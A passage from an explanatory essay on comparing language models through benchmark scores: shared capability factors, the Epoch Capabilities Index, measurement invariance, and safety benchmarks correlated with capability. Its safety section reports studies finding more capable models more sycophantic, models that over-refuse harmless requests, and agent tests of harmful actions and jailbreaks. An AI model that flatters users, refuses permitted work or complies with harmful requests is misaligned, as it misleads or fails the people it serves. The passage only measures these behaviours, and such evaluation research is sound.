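| Sampling | Improve one of the 100 skills | About 81% of benchmarks rise, and the rest do not change |
| Sampling | Improve all 81 skills behind one benchmark equally | Each rises by about 81% as much, on average |
| Mutualism | Raise one skill's own part by 1 point | That skill rises by 1.67 points and each of the others by 0.83 |

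Broad interventions do little to distinguish the three theories. More pretraining compute would raise every score under all three, and so would training that improves everything a benchmark requires. The useful experiments change something narrow and then measure the effect on many benchmarks.

The multiple-choice experiment by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues comes close to this. Fine-tuning on MMLU-style questions also closed the gap between newer and older models on ARC and HellaSwag. A narrow skill that several tests require can therefore affect scores on all of them, as we would expect from sampling and process overlap.

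Damaging a shared component can be just as informative. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment in which researchers continued training a model on text without English. They tracked in-context learning, the ability to infer a task from a few examples in the prompt, with seven symbolic puzzles that contain no natural language. This ability almost disappeared within the first 2,000 training steps, but accuracy on ordinary benchmarks visibly fell only later. Including English in only the first 10% of the training prevented the later damage, as did a technique that limits how far the model's parameters move. In-context learning is a plausible part of what benchmarks share, because many of them seem to depend on it. But the experiment does not show whether it is one component among many or close to g itself.

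In the experiments described earlier, coding scores rose after maths training in some cases and fell in others. A single causal factor can't easily explain this. Mutualism with fixed positive links also has trouble explaining the losses, unless the training directly damages some skills. Sampling can explain both the gains and the losses if fine-tuning strengthens some components and weakens others, but it is hard to refute because it could explain any combination of them.

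The links between skills may depend on a model's training history. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) reports experiments on expressed preferences, not skills. In one case, the researchers trained models to name owls as their favourite animal and checked whether they also began to name the acacia as their favourite tree. Across two models and three such pairs of behaviours, the untrained behaviour never appeared after this training alone or after an earlier "formation" stage alone, but it appeared in 25% to 93% of responses after both stages. If skills work in a similar way, coding ability could affect mathematical ability in one developer's models but not in another's.

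Transfer experiments are also easy to misread. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks that tests whether AI agents learn from experience, identifies two common design mistakes. If the training tasks demonstrate the exact procedure the test requires, an improvement may come from reusing a template. If training and test have nothing in common, a lack of improvement only means there was nothing to transfer. To avoid both mistakes, *GDPevo* specifies in advance which knowledge should carry over and what will change in the test.

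A stronger experiment on benchmark scores would combine these precautions. Researchers could make several copies of each base model and randomly assign them to different kinds of training, such as mathematics, coding, practice with answer formats, and unrelated text of the same length. They would then measure every benchmark immediately and again after preparing all the copies equally for each test. A gain that disappears after equal preparation probably came from familiarity with the task. Remaining gains that are proportional to the loadings, whichever domain the researchers trained on, would be strong evidence for a single causal factor. If gains appear only on benchmarks that need the trained component, sampling would be the better explanation.

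Such an experiment needs large benchmarks and repeated training runs, because the effects may be small. On a test with 500 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of 2.2 points, and the MATH gains in the Qwen models were only 3 and 5 points.

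## Comparing models when their scores share a factor

A buyer choosing between two released models cannot run training experiments on them and usually has only their benchmark scores. The one-factor model helps to interpret those scores if we split each benchmark's specific part in two. One piece is skill that only this benchmark measures. The other is error, which would change if someone repeated the test with new questions. The gap between two models on benchmark b is then

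gap_b = loading_b × difference in g + difference in specific skill + difference in error.

The table applies this to two invented models, with model 1 one standard deviation ahead in g. The units are standard deviations of each benchmark across all models, and positive numbers favour model 1.

| Benchmark | Loading | Part due to g | Specific skill | Error | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
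| Maths | 0.9 | +0.90 | −0.30 | +0.05 | +0.65 |
| Coding | 0.9 | +0.90 | +0.40 | +0.10 | +1.40 |
| Science | 0.8 | +0.80 | 0.00 | −0.15 | +0.65 |
| Long tasks | 0.7 | +0.70 | +0.20 | −0.20 | +0.70 |
| Instruction following | 0.6 | +0.60 | −0.80 | −0.10 | −0.30 |

Model 1 leads by the same amount in maths and science, but its specific maths skill is lower than model 2's. Someone who needs maths done should still choose model 1, but model 1 does not have a particular strength in maths.

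With real models, we can see only the last column and loadings estimated from many other models. Dividing each gap by its loading gives one estimate of the difference in g. The average of the five estimates, weighted by loading²/(1 − loading²), is 1.00. It matches the true difference exactly only by luck, since the standard error is 0.41 and the 95% interval runs from 0.19 to 1.81.

We can look for specific strengths by estimating the difference in g from four benchmarks, using it to predict the gap on the fifth, and subtracting the prediction from the observed gap. The intervals below assume that error makes up 5% of each score's variance.

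| Benchmark | Predicted gap | Observed gap | Residual | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +1.04 | +0.65 | −0.39 | −1.49 to 0.71 |
| Coding | +0.62 | +1.40 | +0.78 | −0.32 to 1.88 |
| Science | +0.83 | +0.65 | −0.18 | −1.11 to 0.76 |
| Long tasks | +0.70 | +0.70 | 0.00 | −0.86 to 0.85 |
| Instruction following | +0.65 | −0.30 | −0.95 | −1.74 to −0.15 |

These data suggest a weakness in instruction following, but only tentatively, because at least one of five intervals would exclude zero by luck about one time in five. They do not establish a specific strength in coding, even though coding has by far the largest gap.

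### Clean sweeps, differences and equal totals

Developers often announce that a new model wins on every benchmark in a list. Suppose that ten benchmarks each have a loading of 0.9 on the shared factor, and that the factor and the benchmark-specific parts of the scores all follow normal distributions. If we pick two models at random, one of them beats the other on all ten benchmarks about 47% of the time. With ten unrelated benchmarks, this would happen 0.2% of the time.

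A clean sweep is still good evidence of higher g. A model that is 1.5 standard deviations ahead in g has an 87% chance of winning all ten benchmarks, while a model with no lead in g has a 0.1% chance. But a sweep is very weak evidence of ten separate strengths. When one of two random models sweeps the other, it has the larger specific part on any given benchmark only about 52% of the time.

A claim such as "better at code than at mathematics" needs more than two percentages, because 80% on an easy coding test may be less impressive than 60% on a hard maths test. The usual remedy is to standardise both scores against other models and subtract one from the other. How far we can trust the result depends on reliability, the share of a score's variance that reflects real differences between models instead of error. If two tests are equally reliable and correlate at r, then

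reliability of the difference = (reliability of each test − r) / (1 − r).

A 500-question test has a reliability of about 0.95 if scores centre on 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points. Two such tests give these results:

| Correlation between the tests | Reliability of the difference | Chance that the difference has the right sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 0.81 | 86% |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 75% |

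The first correlation is the median that Epoch AI found across benchmarks, and the second is as high as the correlation between GSM8K and HumanEval in Krakauer's data. Subtracting one score from the other removes most of the real variation that the two tests share, but the errors in the two scores add up. At a reliability of 0.50, half the variance in "code minus maths" is error, so our best guess of a model's true difference is half the observed one.

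Readers of a leaderboard often compare neighbouring models, whose average scores are nearly equal. These comparisons create apparent trade-offs, just as removing PC1 does, because a model that beats its neighbour on one test will usually lose on another. Suppose coding and maths scores correlate at 0.81 across all models, so that a model's average on the two has a standard deviation of 0.95. Among models whose averages have a standard deviation of only 0.1, the correlation between coding and maths is −0.81, even if no developer gave up one skill for the other.

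The models in such a pair can still differ in real and useful ways. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) compares OpenBuddy and Smaug, two 70-billion-parameter models that differ by only seven correct answers across 5,761 BBH questions. One is better at putting adjectives in order, and the other at logical deduction with three objects. For two versions of Mistral 7B that are 17 answers apart, which one does better depends on whether the correct option is A or C. That difference probably reflects a habit in answering multiple-choice questions rather than a useful skill. Maimon and colleagues also found very different skill profiles in two models with Chatbot Arena ratings of 1322 and 1316.

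Training aimed at one benchmark raises the part of the score specific to that benchmark and the estimate of g, but not g itself. In the invented example, coding carries 36% of the weight in that estimate. If training on similar questions had raised model 1's coding score by another 0.5 standard deviations, its estimated lead in g would grow by 0.36 × 0.5/0.9 = 0.2. Its residuals on the other four benchmarks would fall, as if it had become worse at them relative to its overall level.

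### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a widely used estimate of general capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method, which fits one equation to every available score:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model scores 50% when C equals D. Like a loading, the slope determines how strongly the score responds to capability. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. To raise its score from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 more on ARC-AGI.

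The index can compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models connect them. Suppose model X scored 73% on benchmark 1, model Z scored 50% on benchmark 2, and model Y took both, scoring 50% on the first and 27% on the second. Both benchmarks have a slope of 1.

1. On benchmark 1, 73% means that X is one unit above the difficulty, and 50% means that Y is level with it. X is therefore one unit ahead of Y.
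2. On benchmark 2, Z is level with the difficulty and Y is one unit below it, so Z is also one unit ahead of Y.
3. X and Z are therefore equally capable.

This conclusion depends heavily on Y. If Y's developer had prepared it for benchmark 1 and raised its score there to 62%, X would be only half a unit ahead of Y and would fall behind Z, even though X's and Z's scores hadn't changed. The conclusion also depends on the slopes. If benchmark 2 had a slope of 0.5, Z would be two units ahead of Y and one ahead of X. Real estimates use many connecting models, which reduces the influence of any one of them. Ho and colleagues, for example, had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible scores.

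The equation fits equally well if we add a constant to every C and D, or multiply them all by a constant and divide the slopes by it. Epoch AI therefore fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The current version reports a 90% credible interval for every other model's position relative to those two. Errors in two models' estimates can be correlated, so checking whether their published intervals overlap isn't enough to compare them. The comparison requires an interval for the difference between their estimates, calculated from the same set of draws.

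Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot fully describe a model's capabilities. They used one because it is simple, and to see whether the simplest version would be informative. They defend it mainly by showing how well it predicts other results. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the equation explains 81% of the variance on average. The index, C, also predicts time horizons, which the research organisation METR estimates from how long human experts need for the tasks a model can complete half the time. A linear fit between C and the logarithm of the time horizon explains 85% of the variance, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data.

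A single capability score hides a model's strengths and weaknesses on particular benchmarks. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which includes images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The same contrast appears in the second component, which Epoch AI nicknamed "Claudiness". Epoch AI warns in its *FAQ* that a highly specialised model may have a low ECI even if it is very capable in its own field.

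Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a partial remedy that keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index but re-estimates each model's capability from its scores in one domain, such as maths. A model with a Math ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well in maths as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. In Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), most generations of Claude were above their general level in software engineering and below it in maths, though Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of it in maths. These figures compare models with one another, but they cannot show whether AI is improving faster in maths or in software engineering, because the method scales every domain to rise at the same overall pace.

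The mix of benchmarks also affects what "general" means. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions and answers would stay the same. A collection with many coding tests therefore favours models that are good at coding.

### Four abilities instead of one

A natural extension gives each model four abilities, θ1 to θ4, and each benchmark a loading on every one:

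score = guessing rate + (1 − guessing rate) × σ(a1θ1 + a2θ2 + a3θ3 + a4θ4 − d).

In 2026, researchers fitted a model of this kind, with four abilities, to a table of scores that included people as well as AI models. Most people solve abstract visual puzzles easily but do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models show the opposite pattern. A single capability number can't reproduce both orderings. The four abilities roughly corresponded to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long agentic tasks and older question-answering tests. The four-ability model predicted left-out scores better than the one-ability version.

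However, the table contained only about 6% of the possible scores, and different runs found different sets of abilities. The runs agreed only after the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as average people at everything and that successive releases in a model family usually improve. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. The data clearly support more than one dimension, but the particular four depend partly on those assumptions. An analyst comparing two models on one of the four should check that the result holds in every run.

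### Whether capability has a natural scale

Another objection concerns the size of the gaps between models, and adding dimensions does not answer it. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the data cannot establish this. The S-shaped curve determines how many units of capability separate a score of 27% from one of 50%, and other curves can fit the scores about as well. If each benchmark could have its own curve shape, the scores would determine only the order of the models.

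The size of the gap between two models can depend heavily on the choice of scale. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If capability is proportional to time horizon, that step was larger than all earlier progress in AI combined. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a doubling of the time horizon corresponded to about 5 points, so the same step would be only six or seven points, though Opus 4.6 would still be ahead.

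The objection also applies to changes in the pace of progress. Ho and colleagues found that capability at the frontier rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards, on their original scale, where GPT-5 is at about 2.7. The essay offers another explanation. Many benchmarks introduced since 2024 test maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suit newer models, and their slopes are about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks. Ho and colleagues' test also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. The claim that progress sped up in 2024 therefore needs support from tests that stayed the same throughout. The essay notes that WeirdML, a single benchmark with a shallow slope, showed no acceleration.

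Much of this criticism doesn't affect rankings. Models' ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with their ranks by ECI. It is reasonable to use the index to say that model 1 is probably more capable than model 2, but the claim that model 1 is twice as big an advance as model 2 was depends on a scale that someone chose.

### Judging a training technique

A developer's first model to use a new training technique is often also larger and generally more capable than its predecessor. A higher coding score could come from the technique, the additional compute or both. Comparing many developers doesn't separate these effects if the best-funded ones adopt new techniques first.

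Ho and colleagues met the same problem when they estimated how quickly training methods improve. They used the equation

C = k × log(training compute) + b,

where b represents the quality of the methods. Compute and methods improved together, so a fit across all models could not separate them well. They therefore estimated k only within families that shared a training recipe. The results were 0.18 for LLaMA, 0.20 for LLaMA 2 and 0.12 for LLaMA 3.1. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year, but the range across families runs from 1 (no improvement at all) to 50. A comparison of one technique across a few released models would be even less certain.

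A fair test of a technique holds fixed what comes before it, especially the base model, the compute and the amount of task preparation, and repeats the training with different random seeds. It should not adjust for the finished model's g, because if the technique works by improving general capability, the adjustment removes the effect the analyst is looking for. Adjusting for g makes sense only for the narrower question of whether the technique improves one skill more than the others.

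### Measurement invariance

All these comparisons assume that a benchmark measures the same thing in both models. Psychologists call this measurement invariance. *Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of bias scores in different languages, applies the idea to two versions of a test, whose scores are comparable only if both measure the same thing. For two groups of AI models, the one-factor equation needs an extra term:

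score_b = intercept_b + loading_b × g + specific part_b.

If the groups have different loadings, a one-unit increase in g raises scores by more points in one group than in the other. If only the intercepts differ, one group scores higher at the same g. Newer models outscored older ones on MMLU at equal compute, but the lead nearly vanished after equal fine-tuning, which looks like a difference in intercepts. Such a difference would make every newer model seem more capable than an equally capable older one.

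Researchers can test for invariance question by question. A question shows differential item functioning (DIF) if models from two groups have different chances of answering it correctly despite having the same ability. A 2025 review, *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), described the use of such tests across model families as still nascent. A large application followed in September 2026, when Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, examined five benchmarks with answers from between 1,823 and 5,000 models each. They compared the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families in the following way:

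1. Divide the models into two halves, so that all models from the same uploader are in the same half.
2. In one half, estimate each model's abilities without using the family names.
3. For each question, estimate how much better or worse each family does than those abilities and the question's difficulty would predict.
4. Within each topic and difficulty level, keep the half of the questions on which the families differ least.
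5. Score the models in the other half on these questions, weighted to preserve the original mix of topics and difficulty. Then swap the two halves.
6. Compare the new ranking with rankings from 1,000 random sets of questions of the same size and mix.

The overall rankings hardly changed, and only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs from different families swapped places. Pairs that had been within one percentage point of each other swapped much more often.

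| Benchmark | Close pairs that swapped, low-DIF questions | Close pairs that swapped, random questions |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BBH | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

A lead of less than one point over a model from another family is therefore weak evidence that the leading model is better, even with thousands of questions. No family gained consistently across the benchmarks, so the results do not show that the tests favour Qwen or Llama in general. The new rankings are also not more correct than the old ones. Zheng and Yang warn that their adjustment may have missed real differences in ability, and a family that does unusually well on some questions may have a skill that those questions need.

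The same procedure could compare generations by grouping models by release period instead of family, but matching groups on ability is harder when one group is better at almost everything. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) raises a similar difficulty for language versions of a test, because the language itself changes how well models do overall. Comparing generations would require older and newer models of similar ability, such as large models from 2023 and small ones from 2026. If the newer models do better mainly on multiple-choice questions and the older ones on open questions, the two generations' totals do not mean the same thing.

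### Safety scores that track capability

A developer can claim that a new model is safer because it scores higher on a safety benchmark. If that benchmark has a high loading on g, any more capable model would have scored higher. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) were the first to study this across many safety benchmarks, in *Safetywashing*. They calculated the first principal component of 12 capability benchmarks and correlated it with safety scores, mostly for 26 chat models. All the safety benchmarks were scored so that higher meant safer.

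| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Rank correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognising moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | responses that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | equal treatment in decisions | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| MACHIAVELLI | avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
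| Sycophancy | not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so the first three safety tests resembled the capability benchmarks more than those benchmarks resembled one another. A companion post, *the bitter lesson for ai safety research*, reports a high correlation for around half of safety benchmarks. The choice of metric could matter as much as the topic. Two measures of calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, correlated with accuracy at 0.96 and 0.20.

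Ren and colleagues classed all correlations below 0.40 as low, including negative ones. But a correlation of −0.67, as on their sycophancy benchmark, is a strong relationship with capability in the opposite direction. More capable models in their sample tended to be more sycophantic, so a weak model could look safe on that benchmark without any safety training. A safety benchmark with a high positive correlation can still be useful. A correlation of 0.82 leaves about a third of the variance in the rankings unexplained, and a model that scores well above the level predicted from its capability may have benefited from safety work.

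Later studies found weaker and less stable links. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents choose harmful methods, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a model's rating on LMArena, the successor to Chatbot Arena. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models on four agent-safety benchmarks. On R-Judge, where a model reviews records of agents' actions, the ability to recognise harmless records correlated with MMLU at 0.85 in the first nine models but at 0.16 in 20. An apparent trade-off with AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, also vanished, as the correlation went from −0.64 with seven models to +0.02 with 18. A quarter of random seven-model subsets gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

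Wang and colleagues also adjusted the safety scores for MMLU and GPQA. After the adjustment, AgentHarm still correlated at 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, though the interval was wide (0.17 to 0.97). Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so the correlation supports a claim about that behavior but not about safety in general. AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, which can make a less capable agent look more responsible.

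Safety does not appear to be a single factor. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers to eight safety benchmarks from up to 192 models. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models and fitted poorly. Three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness (correlation 0.01). Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A claim that one model is "safer" than another therefore has to specify the behaviour.

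### How to report a comparison

1. **Models and tests.** Name the exact versions, reasoning settings and benchmarks, and the group of models used to estimate the loadings. Choose the benchmarks before looking at the results.
2. **Overall estimate.** Give the difference in general capability with an interval for the difference itself. For the invented pair: "Model 1 leads by 1.00 standard deviations (95% interval 0.19 to 1.81)." Repeat the estimate with each benchmark left out in turn.
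3. **Specific residuals.** Report the residual and interval for every benchmark, including those close to zero. For a claim such as "better at code than at maths", also give the reliability of the difference.
4. **Adjustments.** List which of scale, base model, release date and test preparation the analysis held fixed, and give the results before and after. If the models come from different families or generations, check whether the order holds on questions with little DIF.
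5. **Claims not supported.** State the conclusions that readers might draw but the data do not justify. For the invented pair, these include a specific strength in coding, a specific weakness in maths, and any prediction of what further training on one skill would do to the others.
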